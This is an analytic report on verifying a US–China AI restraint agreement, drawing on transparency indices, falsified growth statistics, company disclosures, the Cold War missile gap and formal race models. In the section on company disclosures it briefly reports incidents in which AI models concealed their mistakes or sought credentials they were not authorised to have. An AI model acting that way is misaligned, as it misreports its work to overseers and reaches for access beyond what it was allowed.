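where T is the country's transparency that year, δ is how commonly countries report the item, and β is how closely reporting it goes with reporting other items. Take two invented items. With δ = 3 and β = 0.5, a country scoring 0 reports the first item 95 percent of the time and a country scoring 4 reports it 99 percent of the time, so its presence reveals almost nothing. With δ = −2 and β = 1, the figures for the second item are 12 and 88 percent, and a country that reports it is probably an open one.

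A score of 0 is the average for the original countries in 1980. Czechia, a new democracy, climbed from low single digits in 1993 to one of the highest rates of disclosure in the world. Turkmenistan stayed between about −2 and 0, and Eritrea's scores were poor and got worse. *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*, by Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, finds that democracies release more economic data than autocracies at a similar level of development. The comparison has to allow for development because a poor country may release little data for lack of statisticians. Croatia's score jumped between 1999 and 2000, when its authoritarian president Franjo Tuđman died and his party lost power. National wealth is unlikely to explain such a sudden change.

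Some of the scores look unreliable. Denmark's fluctuated wildly in the original index. Those of Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia dropped around the time they joined the European Union and then recovered, though it is unlikely that these countries briefly became secretive. The World Bank also fills in missing data years later, so every country looks less open in the most recent data. This delay caused most of the worldwide decline after 2008 in the original index. The 2024 team therefore stopped at 2015, only three years into Xi Jinping's rule, so the index can't be used to rate China today.

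Autocrats have a domestic reason to withhold figures. Hollyer and colleagues find that autocracies which publish more economic data see more demonstrations and are more likely to fall to mass revolt or become democracies. Citizens can learn from published figures that others know about a failure too, which makes it easier to protest together. Transparency seems to make democracies more stable, according to Princeton SPIA's *Q&A* with the researchers, although part of that finding weakened when the 2024 team repeated the analysis. An assessor should therefore be less suspicious of missing figures in Chinese statistics than in American ones, because Beijing withholds figures even when it has nothing to hide from Washington.

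### Figures that are false

The World Bank rejects figures that fail basic standards, but a plausible lie can get through, and the HRV index would count it as openness. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, tested for such lies by comparing official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night. More economic activity generally means more light, which a statistics office can't easily fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported a larger increase in GDP than democracies did. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so an autocracy that really grew by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent.

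Martinez found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity did not explain the gap, which is some evidence against the possibility that autocracies just use electric light differently. An earlier version of his paper also found that the gap was wider when growth was low, before elections, and after a country had lost its eligibility for foreign aid. Governments have most to gain from exaggerating at those times, and it is hard to see why lighting habits would change then.

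All governments would like to report higher growth. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of the research, suggests that checks and balances stop strong democracies from exaggerating it. It contrasts them with the Soviet Union, which executed the officials who ran its 1937 census because the results were unwelcome. Statisticians in democracies can face pressure too. In August 2025, Donald Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

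The 35 percent is an average for autocracies and shouldn't be applied directly to China. A 2019 study by Chang-Tai Hsieh and three colleagues used tax records to check Chinese growth and concluded that official figures had overstated it by a little under two percentage points a year since about 2008. They traced the problem to local officials, whose superiors reward them for growth. Beijing's statisticians knew that local figures were inflated but didn't correct them enough. China's declaration of its computing capacity under an AI agreement might rest on similar local reports, so it could be false without Xi intending it.

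False figures are more dangerous to an agreement than missing ones. If a government doesn't submit its list of data centres, the other parties notice on the day it is due and can demand it. If the government submits an incomplete list, the other parties may keep to the limits until an independent measurement contradicts it. For AI, the closest equivalents to night-time lights are electricity use, satellite pictures of building sites and records of chip shipments.

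### From economic to military openness

Two voluntary exchanges of security information suggest that a state's openness about its economy is only weakly related to its openness about weapons. Economic data, though plentiful, may therefore be a poor guide to how open a state is about weapons.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual returns since 1987. The forms now cover high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Only about half of the members file in a typical year, and the rest face no penalty. The United States posts its returns online. China has filed every year since 1989, according to the US State Department, which complains that the returns have never mentioned an offensive programme it believes China once had. The Soviet Union also filed returns while its Biopreparat agency was secretly developing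 biological weapons. Israel is a democracy with economic statistics as good as those of other rich countries, but it has never joined the convention and neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

The United Nations has also asked governments since the early 1980s to report their military spending. About 80 did so in some years of the early 2000s, but participation later fell by half or more. China began reporting in 2007. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Chinese military spending is roughly a third above the official budget. China also stopped reporting to a separate UN register of arms sales for about a decade, in protest at the United States listing its sales to Taiwan there. That protest would have been wrongly scored as secrecy.

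Autocrats hide economic failure mainly from their own citizens, whereas any government may hide weapons from its rivals. Democracies' advantage in openness therefore probably shrinks as the subject gets closer to national security. The American defence budget is far more detailed than the Chinese one, but parts of it are classified, and those parts would probably fund any secret military AI programme.

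### Scoring the companies

Most frontier AI comes from companies, which have their own disclosure practices. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities score them on 100 indicators, from training data to whistleblower protection. In the latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), thirteen companies averaged about 40 points. IBM scored highest, with 95. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 32 and 26, while two American companies, xAI and Midjourney, scored lowest, with 14 each. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution about the fall, because the researchers had changed the criteria. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the pattern to the choices of individual companies, because no industry-wide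 incentives are strong enough to explain it.

Only about seven of the indicators listed in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, would directly help a foreign government check a compute cap. They cover the compute used in the final training run and in all the research behind it, the hardware and its provider, the length of the run, the energy it used, and how the company divides its compute among teams. A company could keep all seven secret and still score 93.

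The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports seven experts' safety grades for nine companies in six areas, one of which is information sharing. Anthropic got a B+ in that area, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D, as did xAI. DeepSeek, also Chinese, and the French company Mistral got a D−. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, but Z.ai, unlike xAI, answered the institute's questionnaire.

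The information-sharing grade partly measures whether a company has joined Western initiatives. Five of its ten indicators depend on whether the company has reported to the G7, signed the EU's code of practice, made the safety commitments agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit, answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. A Chinese company has little reason to file a report with the G7. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice.

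The Chinese companies are ahead on another measure of openness, publishing model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can run and test a model whose weights are published. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found on 1 September that the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four open. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the strongest open models are overwhelmingly Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8.

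An American laboratory that has the weights of a Chinese model can test it for dangerous abilities without asking anyone's permission, which would make a pledge to test models before release much easier to check. The weights are less useful for checking a compute cap, because they don't show how much data the model was trained on. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters active at a time, which an outsider can count from the weights, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, while a cap of 10²⁵ would allow about 42 trillion tokens. None of the sixteen open releases that Mozilla examined came with its full data recipe. A company could also publish one model while keeping a stronger one for itself.

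American companies have volunteered some information about their internal work that can't be learned from model weights. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering inside the company at any given time. OpenAI reported six incidents in which its models behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, such as concealing mistakes or seeking credentials they weren't authorised to have. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* notes that no industry-wide standard required these disclosures, so either company could stop making them.

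### What the law requires

The United States has no federal law that makes AI developers report their training runs. In 2023, Joe Biden ordered companies to report the largest ones, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. Since January 2026, it has required large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

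Chinese companies must file a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration before they offer a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public. The agency publishes the names of approved services, but not their test results. The tests mostly check for forbidden content, and the rule exempts systems that a company uses only internally. Chinese law gives the government information that foreigners never see. California requires companies to tell the public somewhat more than China does. The Chinese government could extend its filing system to check whether companies were respecting a compute cap, but the US government would learn the results only if China shared them.

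### The view from Beijing

Liu Chong, a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, argues that American secrecy is the larger worry. It could easily look that way from Beijing. The leading American models are closed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI sells its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to customers it has approved. Baidu, by contrast, published the weights of a new model at about the same time. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a newly released model, citing national security. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his company's possible part in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military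 had used Anthropic's system, and a Chinese analyst is unlikely to know more than he does.

The argument is good for commercial products. But a responsible developer would also be expected to restrict a cyber model, because publishing its weights would give it to criminals. And China is open only about what its companies publish. Foreigners can download Qwen, but they can't find out what the Chinese army does with it, and China has no independent press or legislature to ask.

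### Does open debate reassure a rival?

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) that opposition parties make a democracy's intentions easier for foreigners to judge. An opposition that wants to win office can gain by exposing a bluff. It gains little by attacking a threat that the government is able and willing to carry out, and may prefer to share the credit. The opposition's choice therefore gives foreigners some evidence of whether the threat is real. In 1898 Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. Britain's Liberal opposition publicly backed the government's hard line, and France withdrew.

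Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord took nearly the opposite view in a 1999 article, *The Surprising Logic of Transparency*. Open societies produce many statements, and the press prefers the alarming ones. An already suspicious foreign government can treat the most hostile statements as policy and miss the conciliatory signals that leaders meant it to notice. More information can therefore make a misunderstanding worse in a crisis.

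The two arguments differ over how closely public criticism tracks what the government is doing. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that Washington will cheat on an AI pledge. In the first row below, the opposition is selective about when it accuses the government of cheating. In the second, it makes that accusation most of the time, whether or not the government is cheating. The numbers are invented.

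| | Accuses a cheating government | Accuses an honest government | Beijing's estimate after an accusation | Beijing's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective opposition | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |
| Noisy opposition | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |

With a selective opposition, Beijing learns a lot either way. With a noisy one, it ends up almost where it began.

American debate about AI is closer to the noisy case. In September 2026, California's governor ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations, and two members of Congress proposed prison terms of up to 20 years for breaking a ban on superintelligence. The heads of the leading companies called for slower development while continuing to build. A Chinese official could find a quotation to support almost any conclusion about Washington's intentions. Openness also fails to convince people who expect deception.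 Ken Alibek didn't believe Nixon's public renunciation of biological weapons until he had walked through the former American weapons facilities.

Schultz's argument still applies in one case, when an American opposition party that could gain votes by attacking an AI pledge endorses it instead. Beijing then has a good reason to think the pledge has support that would outlast the president. The endorsement would be weaker evidence about whether classified programmes comply, since most opposition politicians have no access to them. China has no opposition that could give Washington such evidence. Its officials and scholars do disagree in print, but foreigners often can't tell whether an article such as Liu's reflects the leadership's view.

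### Four scores instead of one

The scores below, out of 10, are rough judgements based on the evidence above. Another assessor might set any of them a point or two higher or lower.

| | United States | China | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 9 | 5 | Stronger grounds for doubting Chinese growth figures |
| Military | 6 | 2 | Washington publishes budgets by programme, Beijing mostly totals |
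| Government AI | 4 | 1 | US civilian agencies list their AI uses, but defence and intelligence agencies don't have to |
| Company AI | 5 | 5 | American companies publish more about risks, Chinese companies more weights |
| Average | 6.0 | 3.25 | |

A state's average openness score can rise without anyone learning more about its data centres. The average for the United States is nearly twice China's, but China's would rise to 4.25 if its economic statistics alone became as good as America's.

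The equal scores for company AI also depend on the pledge. For a promise to test models before release, published weights matter a lot, so China might deserve a 7 and the United States a 4. For a compute cap, neither country's companies disclose enough about training to score above about 3.

A government that wanted to break a compute cap would put the forbidden training run where outsiders see least, so a state's lowest relevant score is a better guide than its average. That score is about 3 for the United States (company AI) and 1 for China (government AI). The American government scores 4, but mainly because of its civilian agencies, which are an unlikely place to hide a training run. China would therefore have nearly as much reason as the United States to insist on inspecting the other side's data centres, including government ones.

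## How well each side knows the other's progress

A government asked to limit its AI development needs to know how far behind its rival is. Suppose American developers stop at an agreed limit while China secretly continues, undetected for six months, improving its models as fast as American developers had been improving theirs. China ends up two months ahead if it started four months behind, but is still two months behind if it started eight months behind. An American official who believed the gap was four months might call the agreement reckless, while a colleague who believed it was eight might call it fairly safe, even if they agreed about China's honesty and the quality of the inspectors.

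### Sputnik and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet missile programme had very high priority and might be a crash effort. By August 1958 they thought the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later.

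Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history that stayed secret until 2011, compare the forecasts of early 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

| Date | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
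|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union in these years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the "gap" compared the missiles Washington planned to build with those it expected Moscow to build.

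The SS-6, the Soviet rocket that had launched Sputnik, was enormous, and its fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few. American analysts could observe the tests but knew nothing of that decision. Because the tests continued, they reasonably but mistakenly expected the Soviet Union to deploy the missile widely.

American analysts had clues that the Soviet missile force was small. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts, which had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests, noted that there had been 25 and concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, used American experience to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would require many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any sign of them. By April 1960 a joint working group had examined about 95 suspected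 launch locations and confirmed only the test range.

Air Force officers replied that the agencies hadn't looked in the right places. This was hard to refute, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

### Who gained from the high figures

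The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for them. In the joint estimate of August 1960, the Air Force's intelligence chief forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The CIA's director favored a forecast of 400, and the Army and Navy favored 200. The estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter describe as serving each service's short-term interests.

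The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a motive to give a low estimate, yet theirs came closest to the truth. Knowing who benefits from an estimate is therefore a reason to check it, but not enough reason to reject it.

Democratic politicians gained too. Senators including Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy supported the generals' warnings, and Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. He may have believed the gap was real. Officials briefed him on it, and Day suggests in *Of myths and missiles* that historians compare his speeches before and after the briefing to see whether he toned down his claims.

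The Eisenhower administration found it hard to lower its estimates of Soviet missiles once the public had heard them. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. A year earlier, his predecessor had said that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. The new method was better, but senators suspected that the administration had changed it to suit itself. They questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, about the change for most of a day.

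The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis, but attributes the crisis to the impression that Soviet rocket successes made on everyone from estimators to the public. The CIA had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it is partly right, because a more cautious forecast would not have stopped the Air Force from publicising its own.

### What corrected them

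A satellite in the secret American Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space in August 1960. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In October a new type of Soviet missile exploded during its launch, killing the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. American analysts needed months to work out what had happened, but they learned from it that the Soviet Union already had a successor to the SS-6 and was therefore less likely to deploy the older missile in large numbers.

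In May 1961 the CIA circulated a report from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the Americans and the British. He called the missile gap a hoax, though he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His word alone wasn't enough, but that summer satellite photographs showed two launch complexes. In June US intelligence agencies had estimated current Soviet strength at 50 to 100 launchers, and in September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), reproduced by the Office of the Historian, calls this a "sharp downward revision". Even the new figure was at least twice the true one, and the Air Force still disagreed with it.

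The correction took four years, even though ICBMs need large launch sites that a satellite can photograph. A satellite photo of a data centre reveals much less about the work inside.

### The bomb that came early

American officials had earlier underestimated Soviet progress on the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build one. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, but the CIA repeated its forecast in a memorandum dated 20 September.

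The Americans had underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could find, and they didn't know how much its spies had learned from the Manhattan Project. They discovered the first Soviet nuclear test because an Air Force plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific on 3 September 1949. This method didn't require Soviet cooperation, but it could only detect a bomb that had already exploded.

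Four months after announcing the Soviet test, Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of the government's senior scientific advisers. A government that discovers it has been complacent may find restraint harder to defend than one that was worried all along. The surprises of 1949 and 1957 may also have made analysts more willing to believe the high missile forecasts, since they did not want to be surprised a third time.

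### DeepSeek's six million dollars

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Reports spread that DeepSeek had trained R1 for about $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history.

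The $6 million came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it built R1 on. The company had used 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. The report stated that this covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries, the purchase of the chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis later put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. The servers can be used for many models, so that figure isn't the cost of one model either.

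The fair comparison for DeepSeek's training cost was the cost of a single American training run, which was then tens of millions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours. DeepSeek's saving was therefore real but much smaller than the headlines implied. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that V3 roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. He had reasons to play down DeepSeek's progress, since he competes with the company and was calling for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia's shares recovered within months.

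Andreessen's comparison of DeepSeek's R1 to Sputnik was probably more apt than he intended, because both were real achievements from which people drew exaggerated conclusions. But Chinese secrecy had little to do with the exaggeration about R1, since DeepSeek had published the model's weights and stated what its cost figure left out.

### How many months behind?

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index of capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In Britain, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a shorter lag on cybersecurity tasks for V4 Pro and another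 Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, many abilities | About 8 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese models and closed models, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months |
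| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6½ months |

Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese models because the strongest open-weight models are overwhelmingly Chinese. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which relies on outside data for this comparison, puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones depend heavily on how the analyst defines the lag. New models arrive in jumps, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three solutions: measure from the nearest American model below the Chinese one, measure from the nearest one above, or draw a smooth line through the scores. R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and scored 139.3 on Epoch's index. OpenAI had released o1-mini (136.6)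 on 12 September 2024 and o1 (142.7) on 17 December. R1 was four months behind measured from o1-mini, one month behind measured from o1, and about three months behind measured from a straight line between the two. Epoch's margin of error for R1 runs from about 137 to 141, which covers most of the gap between the two American models, so the scores can't show which estimate is best.

The gap between open and closed models looks larger when measured in index points than in dates. Closed models have led open ones by 8 points this year, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, but the measured lag was four months. Both figures can be right if American models improved unusually fast in the spring. In that case, the open models matched American models that were four months old, but would need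 seven months at the normal rate to reach the current leaders.

Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) both highlighted Stanford University's finding that the leading American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March. A percentage gap in test scores cannot be converted into a lead in time unless one knows how fast scores rise. On Epoch's index, a different measure from Stanford's, GPT-4 scores only 17 percent below GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

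The lag also depends on the ability in question. British and American evaluators jointly tested how well Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, which averaged 76 percent. This result matters more for a pledge about cyberweapons than a general index does.

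None of these estimates covers models that companies or governments have not released. If American companies tested a finished model for three months before releasing it and Chinese companies for one, a measured lag of six months would mean a real lag of eight. A secret military model could make the real lag shorter or longer, and outsiders would have no score for it.

From computing power alone, researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China should be about 13 months behind. Much of the difference between this figure and other estimates may come from distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. An American slowdown might therefore slow Chinese AI too. Counting chips inside China also misses the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases holding 60 hard drives of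 training data, planning to train a model on rented servers there and take it home.

### Can it be dangerous to know?

Two formal models suggest that better knowledge of a rival can make a race less safe. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as planned. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

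A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. If both teams have e = 1 and their capabilities can be anything from 0 to 2, a team that knows only its own capability does best to set its safety at half that number. A team with a capability of 1.5 therefore chooses a safety of 0.75 and runs a 25 percent risk.

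If each team knows the other's capability, the leader's choice depends on how close the rival is. A rival with a capability of 1.3 could score 1.3 by abandoning safety entirely. To match that score, the leader would have to cut its safety level to 0.2, which means an 80 percent risk of disaster. A rival with a capability of 0.4 can't catch up even by abandoning safety, so the leader can take every precaution.

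| Capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 25% | 80% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 25% | 0% |
| Average of all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes rivals safer when one is far ahead and more dangerous when they are close, and in this example the second effect is larger. Teams that didn't know even their own capability would take no risk. The second effect isn't always larger, though. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when each team knows both capabilities and 78 percent when each knows only its own.

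The strongest assumption in the model is that the higher score always wins, so the smallest lead decides everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two countries' scores, country 1 wins with probability

**1 / (1 + e^−m(k₁ − k₂))**

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a country wins 60 percent of the time if m is 2 and 98 percent if m is 20. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains a country little, so even close rivals remain fairly careful. In the main case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, knowing each other's capabilities increases the risk only when m is above about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time. Below that, it reduces the risk.

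They expect small leads to be decisive late in a race or when developers are improving a familiar technology. That may describe AI now, since companies have good evidence that more compute produces better models. But DeepSeek's success with far less compute suggests that skill and luck can still offset a disadvantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the example of the missile gap, when the United States believed it was behind and built more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. They think credible disclosure by Moscow might have prevented this buildup. That is possible, but their model only weakly supports the claim. It treats what each side knows as given, so it cannot represent Khrushchev's bluffing, and the danger it models is an accident during development, not an oversized arsenal. Credible disclosure would also have revealed that the Soviet Union had four launchers, which Khrushchev wanted to hide.

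If democracies care more about avoiding a disaster than autocracies do, a democracy racing against an autocracy still becomes less careful, because it has to respond to its rival's shortcuts. This difference between regimes is an assumption based on research about military casualties, and nobody has measured it for AI.

Neither model includes an agreement between the rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that where agreements are possible, each country can use information to make its restraint depend on the other's. Drafters could try to get that benefit without telling close rivals how close they are. Inspectors could report whether a training run stayed within the cap and keep the model's test scores confidential. Confidentiality would not hide the gap between released AI models, since anyone can compare them.

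### Secrecy and politics

Because of Soviet secrecy, American analysts in 1960 couldn't rule out either a handful of missiles or several hundred. But secrecy doesn't explain why the Air Force chose 700 and the Navy 200 for the same programme. A satellite could narrow the range, but an estimator with a strong motive could still choose the top of what remained, as the Air Force did in September 1961.

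Access to the rival's territory helps with errors caused by secrecy, but for errors caused by political distortion, it is more useful to make the estimators show one another their evidence. In early 1960, for example, the intelligence agencies' joint board made the Air Force hand over its own list of suspected launch sites. Outsiders then judged most of the sites doubtful or worse.

Current estimates of China's progress also come from people and organisations with a stake in the answer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described China as "nanoseconds behind" while arguing that his company should be allowed to sell more chips there. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used a lead of "six to nine months" to argue that every month counted. 80,000 Hours, which criticises both men, wants AI development to slow down, and a longer Chinese lag helps its case. According to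 its parent agency, NIST, CAISI evaluates Chinese models on instructions from Donald Trump's AI Action Plan and describes itself as part of the effort to advance American leadership. The British figure for a similar set of models is only slightly lower than CAISI's, which is some evidence that CAISI isn't favouring American companies.

The Chinese government also has to estimate American progress. Chinese officials who want money for chips presumably gain by saying the Americans are far ahead, and companies that want to look successful gain by saying they are not. Foreigners rarely see these arguments. The Soviet officials who wrongly believed in a secret American biological weapons programme show how long a mistake about a rival can last in a party-state. It might last longer under a personalist ruler whose advisers are afraid to contradict him.

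A democracy conducts more of its debate about a rival's progress in public. This openness helped spread the mistaken belief in a missile gap, and later its correction. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the belief, published the main point of the new intelligence estimate four days after the agencies completed it.

### Making an estimate that others can check

An assessor should begin with a range and say what it measures. For publicly released general-purpose models in 2026, the evidence suggests that China lags by about four to eight months. Including unreleased models might widen the range to between three and ten months, though that is a judgement rather than a measurement. The assessor should give separate figures for what the rival could do and what it will probably do. The agencies of 1960 looked evasive partly because they switched from the first kind of figure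 to the second after politicians had already used the higher number.

The next step is to write down in advance what evidence would change the range. A Chinese model that equalled the American leader on an independent test would shorten the estimated lag, as would the discovery of a large cluster that Chinese companies were renting abroad. If American developers stopped distillation, the lag would probably grow. Inlow's question about construction workers also applies here: what traces would a much larger rival programme leave, and has anyone looked for them?

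The assessor should then ask who benefits if people believe that the rival is close behind or ahead. Chip sellers, armed services and companies that oppose regulation may all benefit. The best check is to find an estimate by someone who has tested the same models and has the opposite interest, or no interest, in the result. If the two estimates roughly agree, the motives behind them matter less.

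The assessor should test the pledge at both ends of the range of estimates for how far behind the rival is. Inspections that discover cheating after six months would catch a rival that started ten months behind before it took the lead. A rival that started three months behind would overtake after three months of cheating, so the agreement would need inspections that find a breach sooner.

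## Which actions show an intention to hold back

A government that promises to restrain its AI developers may be sincere, or it may want its rivals to slow down while it carries on. It would make the same promise in either case. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that a state intending to cheat would be unwilling to take. Most of their work is about how states show they are willing to fight. A government making an AI pledge instead has to reassure its rivals that it does not intend to exploit their restraint.

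### Paying now or paying later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs that they suffer if they break their word, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admits that real leaders don't always behave this way.

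A personalist ruler gains little credibility by tying his hands, because he has no domestic audience to fear. To convince rivals, he has to give something up in advance, and it should be something he himself values, since he can pass a purely financial cost on to the population.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a government pays for mobilising its army whatever happens next, and that mobilising also improves its chances in a war. When his model includes both effects, leaders sometimes bluff, so costly signals are evidence of intentions but not proof.

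Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, complains that scholars had often confused commitment with signalling. A signal reveals what a government wants now, while a commitment changes what it will want later. A government that scrapped a tenth of its AI chips today would reveal something about its present intentions, but it would not be committed to holding back, because it could buy new chips next year.

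### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose a sincere government faces these invented payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 10 | −20 |
| **Government races** | 5 | 0 |

Unlike the countries in Gan's example, this government prefers joint restraint to exploiting its rival, so it will race only if it doubts the rival's intentions. Let q be the chance that the rival is sincere, and assume that a sincere rival holds back and an insincere one races. Holding back is worth 10q − 20(1 − q) and racing is worth 5q, so holding back is better only if q is above 0.80.

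The threshold is high because a government loses 20 if the rival exploits it and gains only 5 by matching a sincere rival's restraint. Two sincere governments can still race, because each also has to worry about whether the other trusts it.

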